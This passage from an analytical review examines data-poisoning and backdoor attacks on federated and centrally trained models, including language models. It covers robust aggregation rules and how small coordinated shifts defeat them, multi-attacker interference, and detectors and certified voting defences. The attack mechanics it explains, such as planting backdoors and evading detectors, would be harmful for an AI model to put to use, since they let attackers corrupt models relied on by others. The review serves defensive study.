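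In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 participants are dishonest. To make their shared value the median, the attackers need two honest values to be further out than their own. The paper's formula allows a shift of 1.75 standard deviations, which looks slightly too large because it counts all 50 participants as honest. Among the 26 honest participants, about two should have values beyond 1.4 standard deviations. A shift of 1.4 is still a serious error, because the average of 26 honest values would typically be off by only 0.2 standard deviations, and in a random direction, while the attackers push the same way in every round.

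The attack also works against Krum, because the malicious update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Suppose honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d weights. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². If a malicious update shifts every weight by zσ from the average, its squared distance from each honest update is about (1 + z²)dσ², which is smaller whenever z is below 1.

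An attacker could instead put the whole change into one weight. By the same arithmetic, Krum might accept an update to a million-weight model in which one weight is nearly 1,000 standard deviations off. Bulyan, a later rule, prevents this by using Krum to select a set of updates and then applying a trimmed mean to each weight. It tolerates only about a quarter of participants being dishonest, and Baruch and colleagues report that their small shifts defeat it too. With 20% of participants corrupt, they cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by 50%. In other runs they planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. They argue that AUROR would also fail, because it keeps the larger cluster around the median, much as a trimmed mean does.

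The median can move the model in the wrong direction even when it is a value sent by an honest participant. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which is within the honest range but has the opposite sign to the honest average.

Krum can also make an attack easier because it selects a single update instead of averaging them. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports an experiment with ten participants in which Krum selected the malicious participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Without averaging to dilute the update, the attacker only had to double its size, and the final model still performed well on its normal task.

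More recent results show that strict rules can reduce accuracy when participants' data differ. Lai and colleagues tested defences against their 2025 attack, in which compromised clients all steer training towards one backdoored model. With 1% of clients compromised, the attack succeeded up to 91.6% of the time against clipping with noise. Krum stopped most of the attack but reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 24.9%. A rule that reverses the change to any weight when too few clients agree on it reduced that accuracy by 61.5%. Statistical tests found no significant difference in size or direction between malicious and honest updates.

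### The argument that robustness conflicts with learning

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that such failures are unavoidable. A participant joins because other people's data contain something its own lack. The useful updates are therefore ones it couldn't have produced itself, so it must decide whether to accept them without knowing what they should look like.

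Robust rules fall into two groups. Distance-based rules, such as Krum and clipping, accept an update if it lies within some distance δ of a reference point. An attacker can send any update within that limit, and over τ rounds can move the model by up to τδ. To choose a limit that admits only good updates, a participant would have to know which updates are good. A participant who knew that could search for a good update alone and wouldn't need the others.

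Behaviour-based rules evaluate an update by whether it makes the model better or worse on some test data. A participant whose data represent the whole task can judge updates accurately, but it can also train a good model alone. If its data don't represent the whole task, it will misjudge updates about cases it hasn't seen.

In one of their experiments, 18 honest and two malicious participants trained models to recognize handwritten digits, each limiting the others' updates to within δ of its own. With δ at 0.5, the attackers made little progress, but the honest participants' models learned nothing in 50 passes even without an attack. With δ at 5, the honest participants' models learned quickly, but the attackers overwrote them almost completely in 50 passes. Letting participants calculate δ from the variation among updates made matters worse, because attackers could nearly triple δ by sending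 updates that increased the variation.

A test on medical data shows that an overall error rate can hide such an attack. Ten participants, two of them malicious, trained models to predict diabetes using three distance-based rules. The error rate was 32%, as good as in the study whose set-up the test copied. But the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and the error rate was this low only because most patients in the test set didn't have it.

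Raynal and Troncoso tested behaviour-based rules by giving one of ten participants a tenth of the digit data and having it judge the others' updates. Although every participant was honest, it accepted about a third of the harmful updates (31.5% with one rule and 36.9% with another). They counted an update as harmful if it failed the same test on the full dataset, so some of these mistakes may have mattered little. A server that judged updates with its own test data faced the same trade-off. This suggests that FLTrust would too, though they didn't test it.

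### Does the argument hold for every rule?

Their theorem on distance-based rules concerns a participant who can perfectly separate good updates from bad ones, but a robust rule can be useful without doing that. Taking the median doesn't require identifying who is dishonest, and in Yin and colleagues' formula, a group with 10% Byzantine members still has a fifth of the error of someone training alone. There is some manipulation but much more learning, so collaboration can be worthwhile even if any room for learning is also room for manipulation.

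That reply relies on participants having similar data. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't. For a slightly modified Krum, the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of honest updates from that average, where

κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

With ten participants, two of them Byzantine, κ is 8, so the result is off by at most 2.8 times the typical honest spread, whatever the attackers send. This limit is small when participants are alike and large when they differ, which is also when they have most to learn from each other. The conflict Raynal and Troncoso describe therefore remains, but only as a matter of degree. Theorists are still refining such guarantees. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, deals with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates.

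The argument about behaviour-based rules has a different gap, which is its premise that judging an update is about as hard as learning the task. Testing a model usually takes far less data than training one. A random sample of 10,000 labelled pictures can measure a classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point, however large the classifier is, while training a good one may take millions. A server with a modest, representative test set can therefore reject updates that damage overall accuracy and still gain a lot from the participants. Such testing doesn't help against backdoors, because the test set won't contain the trigger.

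Some defences fall outside both groups. Raynal and Troncoso leave out methods that clean participants' data or change how they train, since a malicious participant can ignore the instructions. They didn't test combinations of distance and behaviour checks, though they expect these to fail too. Their analysis also doesn't directly cover systems that train separate models on separate sets of participants and combine their predictions by vote.

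They acknowledge that the risk is acceptable in some applications. An advertising company may tolerate a little manipulation in return for better predictions, but a hospital may not.

### Filters that leak and models that start again

The accumulation of small errors is a particular problem for models that never stop training, such as a keyboard's word predictor, which has to keep up with new vocabulary. A filter that stops 95% of malicious updates lets through as many in 2,000 rounds as would get through in 100 rounds with no filter. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* calls this backdoor leakage and proposes shadow learning to deal with it.

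Shadow learning trains two models. The main model learns continuously from all participants, including attackers, and the system assumes it has a backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, learns only from participants who pass a filter, and stops training early. The system uses the main model's answer unless it is the one the attacker wants, in which case it uses the shadow model's answer. If the data for the attacker's answer change, the server discards the shadow model and trains a new one.

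Stopping early works only if the model learns its normal task faster than the backdoor. In the experiments, it did so when the malicious share was small, but learned the backdoor faster when the share was large. The filter can therefore miss a few attackers, as long as it removes enough of them to keep the malicious share small.

These are attack success rates on handwritten characters after long training:

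| Defence | 15% of participants malicious | 45% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping with noise | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 100% |
| Shadow learning | 0.7% | 5.0% |

When participants had different data, shadow learning held the rate to 3.1–11.1%, but this required each participant to send the server a summary of its examples that had the attacker's target label. When each participant sent only one summary of all its examples, the rate was 57–74% because the filter couldn't distinguish unusual participants from malicious ones.

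In its basic form, the method also requires the server to know which answer the attacker wants, and protection weakens as the list of possible answers grows. The threat model assumes that attackers can choose their data but must compute their updates honestly, perhaps on tamper-resistant hardware. It therefore excludes model replacement and the small coordinated shifts of Baruch and colleagues.

### Language models trained by many parties

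Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. The filtering in Biswas and colleagues' 2026 experiments protected language models, which is encouraging, but the result applies only to the attacks they tried. Krum also looked safe until somebody designed an attack specifically to defeat it.

Training a whole model jointly is harder to protect. The worst-case factor √d is about 268,000 for Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. Krum would have to compare 2,415 pairs of updates from the model's 70 contributors in every round. The comparisons would need little compute relative to the training itself, but the uncompressed updates would take up about ten terabytes at two bytes per weight.

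Volunteers who split a model by layers can't use robust averaging between stages. If only one participant computes a given group of layers, as in Ersoy and colleagues' attack on a pipeline, there is no other result to compare with that participant's. Several participants could compute the same stage and check each other's results, but adding even one more participant would roughly double the computation for that stage.

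## What happens when several attackers poison the same dataset?

Proofs about robust averaging assume the worst case, in which all the dishonest participants work together. But independent attackers who poison the same dataset may not know about each other, and their goals may conflict. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) found that such attackers mostly ruin one another's backdoors, and called this the backfiring effect. Datta and Shadbolt (2022) studied the effect further and described it as a natural defence.

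### A game with one shared pool

Both studies set up a single-round game in which several attackers and one trainer put pictures into a shared pool. Each attacker chooses a trigger (a random pattern of coloured pixels), a target label, and the fraction of their own pictures to poison. The trainer can't tell which pictures are poisoned. An attacker's payoff is their attack success rate, and the trainer's payoff is one minus the average of those rates.

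Datta and Shadbolt compared one attacker with 100 on four datasets, each with ten classes:

| Dataset | Success, one attacker | Average success, 100 attackers | Standard deviation between attackers | Triggered pictures classified correctly, 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 27.5% | 22.2 points | 10.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.1% | 12.3% | 19.1 points | 10.4% |
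| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 12.1% | 14.0 points | 15.5% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 100% | 12.6% | 15.4 points | 10.0% |

A network that guessed at random would give an attacker's label 10% of the time, so three of the four averages are close to chance. The average for MNIST is nearly three times as high.

The last column is less reassuring for the trainer, because the network rarely gave the right label even though the attackers rarely got the one they wanted. An attacker who would accept any wrong label therefore still succeeded. Poisoning may not have caused all of these errors. The triggers replaced about 55% of each picture's pixels with random colours, so a network trained on clean data would probably misclassify many of those pictures too.

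### Interference or dilution?

If V is the trainer's share of the pool, p is the poisoned fraction of each contribution and N is the number of attackers, each attacker's poison makes up

(1 − V) × p / N

of the pool. In this experiment V was 0.2 and p was 0.55, which gives 44% for one attacker and 0.44% for each of 100. A hundredfold dilution could explain much of the fall in success. However, the paper's appendix explains that Datta and Shadbolt fixed each attacker's amount of poison according to the largest number of attackers they planned to test. The lone attacker therefore also had only 0.44% of the pool, or 264 of 60,000 pictures on CIFAR-10. Those 264 pictures succeeded 89.8% of the time alone and 12.1% of the time alongside 99 rivals. The poison of the other attackers must account for the difference.

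But the total poison rose from 0.44% of the pool to 44%, far more than any trainer is likely to face. The 44% figure is also hard to reconcile with the reported validation accuracy of 84.6%. If 44% of the validation pictures also had triggers and attackers' labels, and the network gave the attacker's label to 12.1% of those, its accuracy could be at most 56% + 44% × 12.1%, or about 61%. The validation set may have contained much less poison than the stated settings imply.

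The 2021 experiments did dilute each attacker's poison. The attackers always shared 60% of the pool and poisoned a fifth of their contributions, so each one's poison fell from 12% of the pool with one attacker to 2.4% with five:

| Attackers | Each attacker's poison | Average success, MNIST | Average success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 6% | 53.1% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 4% | 27.0% | 28.9% |
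| 4 | 3% | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 11.3% | 12.7% |

Dilution probably wasn't the main cause of this decline, though it may have contributed. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments on CIFAR-10, small patches still worked every time at a poison rate of 1%. A test with a lone attacker holding 2.4% of the pool would separate the two explanations.

Datta and colleagues then let one of the five attackers double p from 0.2 to 0.4. That attacker's success rate rose from 13.3% to 98.3% on MNIST and from 10.0% to 53.3% on CIFAR-10, while none of the others exceeded 25%. In these experiments, p sets how many pictures are poisoned, the area of the trigger and how densely its pixels fill that area. The attacker therefore had twice as many poisoned pictures and at least four times as many altered pixels in each, so the stronger trigger may have mattered more than the extra pictures.

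When all five attackers raised p to 0.9, their success rates fell to about 3% on MNIST and 7–8% on CIFAR-10, which Datta and colleagues compare to mutually assured destruction. The result is puzzling because the attackers all had the same target label, "2" on MNIST and "bird" on CIFAR-10. Pictures covered in noise and labelled "bird" would have made up 54% of the CIFAR-10 pool, so a network trained on it should classify almost any noisy picture as a bird. In a similar test in the 2022 paper, five attackers with one target label and very dense triggers succeeded 98.4% of the time. The 2021 figures for p = 0.9 are therefore weak evidence that attackers fail when they all escalate.

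### Random answers or a few winners?

Datta and Shadbolt explain the low averages by saying that a trigger makes the network choose a label at random. The variation in success rates between attackers doesn't fit that explanation well. In the CIFAR-10 test with 100 attackers, each attacker had about 96 test pictures, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 14.0 percentage points. If the network had chosen a label at random for each picture separately, the standard deviation would have been about 3 points. If it had instead chosen one label at random for each trigger, each attacker would have succeeded always or never, and the standard deviation would have been about 30 points.

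*Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) reports results at the second extreme. In most of its runs with ten attackers whose triggers replaced every pixel, the attackers' success rates averaged 10% with a standard deviation of 31.6 points, which is possible only if one attacker succeeded every time and the other nine never did. With 100 attackers, eight to ten succeeded every time. Both results are about what would happen if the network gave every noise pattern the same label and a tenth of the attackers happened to have chosen that label.

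A trigger that replaces the whole picture has little practical use, but the same pattern appeared with triggers covering about 40% of the pixels when the trainer combined several separately trained networks. With two, five or ten attackers, exactly one succeeded every time and the others never did. An average success rate of 10% across ten attackers can therefore mean that one of them has a backdoor that always works.

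### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem in Datta and Shadbolt's original paper concerns what happens as the number of attackers grows without limit. It states that the label for a triggered picture becomes a uniform random draw from all the labels, so the success rate tends to one divided by the number of labels. The proof sketch splits the loss into one part for the clean picture x and one for the trigger ε:

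L(x + ε, y) = L(x, y) + L(ε, y)

It then treats the triggers and their targets as random and concludes that the network's predictions are random too. The usual classification losses don't split in this way, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they did. A network with enough capacity can memorise which trigger goes with which label, just as a telephone directory lists the right number for each name even though the numbers are more or less random.

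The second theorem, on capacity, assumes that each backdoor needs its own subnetwork, a small group of weights that responds to the trigger, and that a network of fixed size can hold only a limited number of them. Training adds a subnetwork if doing so lowers the total loss over the pooled data, which favours subnetworks that serve several attackers. The claim that the network learns far fewer backdoors than there are attackers comes from the experiments, not the proof.

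The experiments don't support the idea that the attacks fail because a network lacks room for several backdoors. Datta and Shadbolt tested networks with between 15,722 and 128.8 million weights, and five attackers were enough to reduce the average success rate to below 40% across these networks. They conclude that the attacks backfire regardless of the network's capacity. They also cite a study in which one backdoor occupied 0.05% of a network, so 100 backdoors of that size would need only 5%.

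A supporting lemma estimates that an attacker relying on quantity alone would need more than twice as much poison as there is other data in the pool. This assumes that adding the backdoor raises the loss on clean pictures by as much as it lowers the loss on poisoned ones. The lone attacker with 264 pictures shows that this assumption is unrealistic, since a backdoor barely raises the loss on clean pictures.

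### Why similar triggers get in each other's way

A simpler explanation is that the network has trouble telling the triggers apart. Suppose a model responds to a trigger t with the score v·t, where v is a list of learned weights. Two attackers have triggers t₁ and t₂, each of length 1, with an overlap of c = t₁·t₂. Each poisoned picture moves v by a small amount g along its trigger if the attacker wants a high score, or in the opposite direction if the attacker wants a low one. After k pictures from each attacker, the score for the first trigger is

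kg(1 − c) if the attackers want opposite answers, and kg(1 + c) if they want the same answer.

With no overlap, neither attacker affects the other. Datta and Shadbolt measured the overlap between the triggers of five attackers and varied their target labels, so their results allow a rough comparison:

| Pixels replaced | Overlap c | 1 − c | 1 + c | Average success, five different labels | Average success, one shared label |
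|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 55% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 6.6% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.72 | 31.3% | 98.4% |

Sharing a label helped at every density, as the formula predicts. Denser triggers are also stronger, which would raise the last column even without any overlap. The 31.3% is again an average of very uneven results, with two attackers succeeding 75.9% and 61.7% of the time and two others almost never.

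The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with 100 attackers, each with the same amount of poison. When they were divided equally among five labels, they succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, about what a random choice among those labels would give. When they all chose "deer", the average was 99.8%. The number of attackers and each attacker's share of the pool were the same in both cases, so the conflicting labels caused the failure.

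If overlap causes the conflict, attackers should do better with triggers that have nothing in common. Datta and Shadbolt used orthogonal matrices to generate triggers with almost no overlap, and success stayed low even when every attacker chose the same label. They take this as a sign that coordinating triggers is futile. But the new triggers were also much fainter, because the formula blends the pattern into the picture instead of replacing pixels, with a typical weight of 1/√32 (about 0.18) for pictures 32 pixels wide. The network still classified about 58% of the triggered pictures correctly, compared with 10–16% for the ordinary triggers at medium density. It had apparently learned to ignore the faint triggers, so the test is weak evidence on whether strong, well-separated triggers would interfere with each other.

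### How ordinary defences change the game

Cooperation works less well if the trainer uses a defence. Datta and Shadbolt tested backdoor adversarial training, in which the trainer adds triggers to some pictures and trains on them with the correct labels. This cut the average success rate from 93.7% to 27.4% for five attackers who shared a label, but raised it from 6.6% to 15.4% for five with different labels. A defence against one attacker can therefore help several, perhaps by weakening rival attacks that were interfering with one another.

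At the game's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy, the paper puts the attackers' success rate at 20.3%. This is an average over three ways of choosing labels. Attackers who can agree on a label would choose the best of the three and reach 27.4%.

Datta and Shadbolt suggest that a trainer who expects several attackers could concentrate on other kinds of robustness. This seems risky, because a trainer can't know how many attackers there are or whether they have agreed on a label. Attackers can also turn to evasion, which means making small changes to pictures at test time. In the same experiments, these changes still caused errors, however many people had poisoned the training data.

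### Defences that exploit the effect

Datta and colleagues based two defences on backfiring. The first, agent augmentation, simulates extra attackers. The trainer adds random triggers to some of its own pictures but keeps the correct labels, which trains the network to ignore such patterns. The second, agent indexing, trains a separate network for each contributor, using everyone else's data. When a contributor later submits a picture, the network trained without that contributor's data classifies it.

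These are the average attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. CutMix, a standard technique that pastes part of one picture into another, is included for comparison.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 5 attackers | 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% (92.6%) | 22.3% (88.6%) | 9.3% (74.5%) |
| CutMix | 45.8% (84.5%) | 17.8% (82.0%) | 7.8% (72.7%) |
| Agent augmentation | 7.4% (78.9%) | 6.5% (78.5%) | 3.1% (71.0%) |
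| Agent indexing | 4.5% (87.6%) | 3.7% (89.4%) | 2.2% (82.1%) |

The first row shows how much clean accuracy falls when the attackers are left to compete. With 100 attackers, it was 18 points lower than with one, although the total amount of poison was the same. On MNIST, it fell by 28 points. The 2022 paper reports almost no loss on three of its four datasets, but its validation accuracy has the problem described above.

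Agent augmentation stopped the lone attacker but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 14 points, which few trainers would accept. Indexing lowered it by five points, but a pool with 100 contributors requires 100 networks, and the trainer must know who is submitting each picture. Two attackers who share a trigger and a label can defeat indexing, as can one person with two accounts. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the picture comes from the car that photographs the sign, not from the attacker.

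The low-loss subspace method is meant to work without identifying the person who submits a picture. Datta and Shadbolt start several copies of a network from the same weights and train each on the data of all contributors but one. A penalty in the loss keeps the copies' weights close together. The trainer then uses the midpoint of the copies' weights, or combines the predictions of 1,000 mixtures of the copies. The aim is for the network to ignore a trigger and still recognise the picture, which backfiring alone doesn't achieve.

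The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a small network. With five attackers and no defence, the network classified 13.5% of triggered pictures correctly. Agent augmentation raised this to 36.5%, indexing to 49.5% and the subspace method to 55.0%. The attack success rate with the subspace method was 3.4%. The comparison covers only triggered pictures, so it doesn't measure how the method affects accuracy on ordinary ones. Training takes a lot of computation, since the copies went through their data 5,000 times, compared with about 30 for the ordinary network.

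### Rival triggers in a language model

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and much of the interference seems to come from noise patterns that the network has trouble distinguishing. Text triggers can be much easier to distinguish. Two rare strings may share no tokens, which makes the overlap c close to zero. In the single-pass calculation, another attacker's documents then act like clean text, adding training steps without changing the weights that respond to the first trigger.

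The amounts of poison also differ greatly. If 100 attackers each planted 250 documents like those of Souly and colleagues in a dataset of 260 billion tokens, the poison would total 42 million tokens, or 0.016% of the data. In the image experiment with 100 attackers, it made up 44%. Language models also have to learn vast numbers of separate associations, such as the birthplaces of obscure footballers, and a simple backdoor is one more association. Backdoors with distinct triggers should therefore be able to coexist in one language model. This is a prediction from the mechanism, not an experimental result, but it gives trainers little reason to hope that attackers will cancel each other out.

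Attackers are more likely to interfere with each other when they compete over the same prompt. Suppose two phone makers each plant documents claiming that their own phone is better. No trigger separates the two claims, so the earlier calculation for contradictory labels applies. If one company plants 250 documents and the other 750, and little else on the web compares the two phones, the model's probabilities for the two answers would tend towards 25% and 75%. Groups that spread the same claim would strengthen each other's attacks, as the image attackers did when they all chose "deer".

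## Can poisoned examples be found or neutralised before and during training?

A trainer can't count on attackers to ruin one another's backdoors, so it needs its own defence. It can try to find and delete the poisoned examples, or it can train in a way that stops a few examples from changing the model much. Both approaches can also reduce what the model learns from rare but honest data, because software has trouble distinguishing a small group of poisoned examples from a small group of unusual ones when it has no information about who supplied them.

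### Spectral signatures

A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" gets that label for a different reason from a real speed-limit sign, so a trained network should give the two different features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a detector:

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, collect the features of every example with that label and subtract their average.
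3. Find the direction v along which these features vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each example x by ((f(x) − average) · v)², where f(x) is its features.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples and train a new network on the rest.

If a share p of the class is poisoned, and the average features of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance Δ apart, the poison adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. In a hypothetical class with 5% poison, a gap of 12 and a variance of 1 within each group, the added variance is 6.84. That line becomes the direction of greatest variation, and poisoned examples score about 131 on average, compared with 1.4 for clean ones.

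Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/p, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. This requires a gap of about 11σ with 5% poison and about 77σ with 0.1%. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the proof doesn't cover them.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000. The triggers were small marks, in some cases a single pixel. In the least successful clean-up, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of marked test pictures, compared with 74.2% before the clean-up and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation was not useful on raw pixels, because clean pictures vary too much.

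The trainer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures. The method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the trainer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it deletes 375 pictures from each of ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 pictures are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. Overall accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, but it may have fallen on unusual pictures, which are the most likely to get high scores.

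A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* was still concerned, after reading Tran and colleagues' reply, that nobody had tested whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm. Tran and colleagues had merged cats and dogs into one class, and the detector still worked, but cats and dogs are two large groups rather than a few odd pictures. The attacker in the paper knows the network and the training method, but none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

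### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also look for a second group within each class. They record the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per example, and use k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each class into two clusters. K-means always produces two clusters, even when there is no poison, so the trainer then has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

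- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the cluster and have it label the missing examples. If it gives most of them the label of some other class, they are probably poison.
- **Size.** Poison should form a small cluster, while a clean class should divide more evenly.
- **Fit.** A silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data, and a high score suggests poison.

With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poisoned, and on film reviews with 10% poisoned.

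The retraining test was the most reliable way to identify the poisoned cluster. Cluster sizes could mislead, because a clean class of digits split 70/30, almost exactly like a class of warning signs in which 30% of the examples were poisoned. Silhouette scores could also mislead, because the range for poisoned classes (0.09 to 0.33) overlapped the range for clean ones (0.07 to 0.11).

A trainer who has found the poisoned images can correct their labels and continue training the network instead of starting again. On the digit images, this removed nearly all of the backdoor in 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while training a new network took 80 passes through the full dataset.

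The retraining test could easily flag clean data as poisoned. If a small cluster contains every example of an unusual way of writing "4", and a network trained without them reads them as "9", the test would mark them as poison. Chen and colleagues got almost perfect results on varied classes, such as one that combined sevens, eights and nines, but these too consisted of large groups.

They argue that an attacker who doesn't control the network or its training would have trouble evading the method, but they say this needs further work, and they didn't test an attacker who tried.

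### When poison is too rare to stand out

Both detectors need a fairly large share of poison, for the same mathematical reason. Dividing a class into groups with shares p and 1 − p, whose averages are Δ apart, reduces the average squared distance from each example to its group's centre by p(1 − p)Δ². K-means looks for the division with the largest reduction. If the class also has two natural halves a distance D apart, separating those gives a reduction of D²/4. The poison has to beat that figure to get its own cluster:

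| Poison's share of the class | Gap Δ needed to beat the natural split |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 × D |
| 1% | 5 × D |
| 0.1% | 16 × D |
| 0.00016% | about 390 × D |

The last row corresponds to the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues hid among the equivalent of 155 million documents. Pretraining text also has no classes such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", so a trainer would have to search all the documents together or invent categories.

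An attacker can also design poisoned examples to resemble honest data inside the network. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* that most detectors assume poisoned and honest examples have separable features, so breaking that assumption is an obvious way to try to evade them.

### Following each example's loss

Gao and colleagues designed a detector, Telltale, for companies that collect data from many contributors and resell it. Such a company doesn't know how much of its data is poisoned or which models its customers will train, and it may have no verified clean data for comparison.

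Telltale records the loss on each example after every pass through the data. It keeps only the losses recorded after the network has mostly finished learning, when those of poisoned and honest examples differ more clearly. A small network compresses each example's record, and a Fourier transform then describes it by the strength and timing of its fluctuations. DBSCAN, a clustering method, groups similar records and treats the rest as outliers. Unlike k-means, it can leave a clean dataset as a single group.

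| Test | Poison rate | Poison found | Honest examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 2% | 97.6% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, no poison | 0% | n/a | 1.24% |

A partial backdoor works only on inputs from one class. To create it, the attacker also adds marked pictures from other classes with their correct labels, so the mark alone doesn't predict the attacker's chosen label. Gao and colleagues report that spectral signatures and activation clustering don't work against it. They found that ASSET, a newer method that needs some clean data, caught only 73.4% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 37.5% of the clean ones.

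The paper's abstract slightly overstates these results. It claims at least 95.52% detection and no more than 0.61% false alarms in all evaluations, but the figures for spoken digits and for unpoisoned CIFAR-10 are outside those limits.

Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of the deleted data is unpoisoned. In the clean-label test, 25 of the 50,000 pictures (0.05%) were poisoned. Telltale flagged 24 of them and about 305 unpoisoned pictures, so only 7% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. On the unpoisoned dataset, Telltale flagged about 620 pictures and ASSET flagged more than 18,000, or 37%.

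In one test, the trained network misclassified 61 of the 104 wrongly flagged pictures, so they weren't a random sample. Gao and colleagues compare such pictures to noise, but the pictures could equally be rare cases that the network hasn't learned yet. A company that deletes them may make its dataset worse for the people or situations it already covers badly.

Gao and colleagues also examined 67 poisoned pictures that Telltale missed in the same test. The network didn't give the attacker's label to 40 of them, so those probably contributed little to the backdoor, but the other 27 could have contributed to it.

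The text experiments used small classifiers. A more basic difficulty is that a large language model is trained on most pretraining documents about once, which leaves no series of losses to analyse. Telltale's networks usually passed through the data 50 to 150 times. The trainer could measure every document's loss on 30 saved versions of the model, but each measurement takes roughly a third as much computation as training on the document, so 30 of them would take about ten times as much as the training run. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to make this practical.

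### Training separate models and taking a vote

A trainer can also leave the poison in and limit its influence. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k separate parts, train one model on each, and use the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding one poisoned example affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

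Suppose 35 models vote "stop sign" and ten vote "speed limit". Moving one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit" cuts the lead of 25 by two. If 12 poisoned examples each move one vote, the result is 23 to 22 and the answer stays the same. A thirteenth could reverse it. In general, the answer stays the same if the number of poisoned examples is less than half the lead. If it is exactly half, the vote could be tied, and the answer would depend on how the trainer breaks ties.

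This is a certified defence, and it holds even if the attacker knows the method, the rule for dividing the data and all the honest examples. It applies to one prediction at a time, so some predictions are strongly protected and others not at all. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added pictures on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Digits are easier to learn from a small share of the data, so the trainer can use many more models before they start to disagree. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later proposed a version with stronger guarantees that doesn't simply divide the data into separate parts.

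### What it takes to survive 250 documents

The winning answer is guaranteed to withstand 250 poisoned documents only if it leads by at least 500 votes (501 if it would lose a tie). That requires at least 500 models if they all agree, and more if they don't. The table assumes all the dissenting models give the same wrong answer and each model has one weight for every 20 training tokens.

| Models that give the winning answer | Models needed | Size of each, 260 billion tokens in total | Size of each, 32 trillion tokens in total |
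|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 26 million weights | 3.2 billion weights |
| 75% | 1,000 | 13 million weights | 1.6 billion weights |
| 60% | 2,500 | 5.2 million weights | 640 million weights |

The first total is the amount of text used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a model with 13 billion weights. Replacing that model with 500 models of 26 million weights each would protect the answers but make them far worse. With as much text as DeepSeek-V4 trained on, each of the 500 could be a respectable small language model. But the trainer would have to run all 500, with 1.6 trillion weights in total, to produce each token, and the result would probably still be much worse than one large model trained on everything.

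A chatbot also writes hundreds of tokens per answer, and guaranteeing the whole answer would require a lead of 500 on every token. Such leads are unlikely in free text, where several next words are often equally good and split the vote.

The guarantee also applies to accurate documents. If no set of 250 added documents can change an answer, then 250 accurate web pages about a rare disease can't change it either. Those pages might correct half of the 500 models, but if the other half all repeat the same common mistake, the correct answer doesn't win the vote. A large model trained on all the data could learn from every page.

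In practice, voting would probably protect against far more poisoned documents than the proof guarantees. The proof assumes that one document can control a model, but 100 weren't enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in any of Souly and colleagues' models. If each small model also needed more than 100, an attacker would have to supply over 25,000 documents to control a majority of 500 models. Nobody knows whether 100 documents would also be too few for other backdoors or much smaller models.

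### Differential privacy

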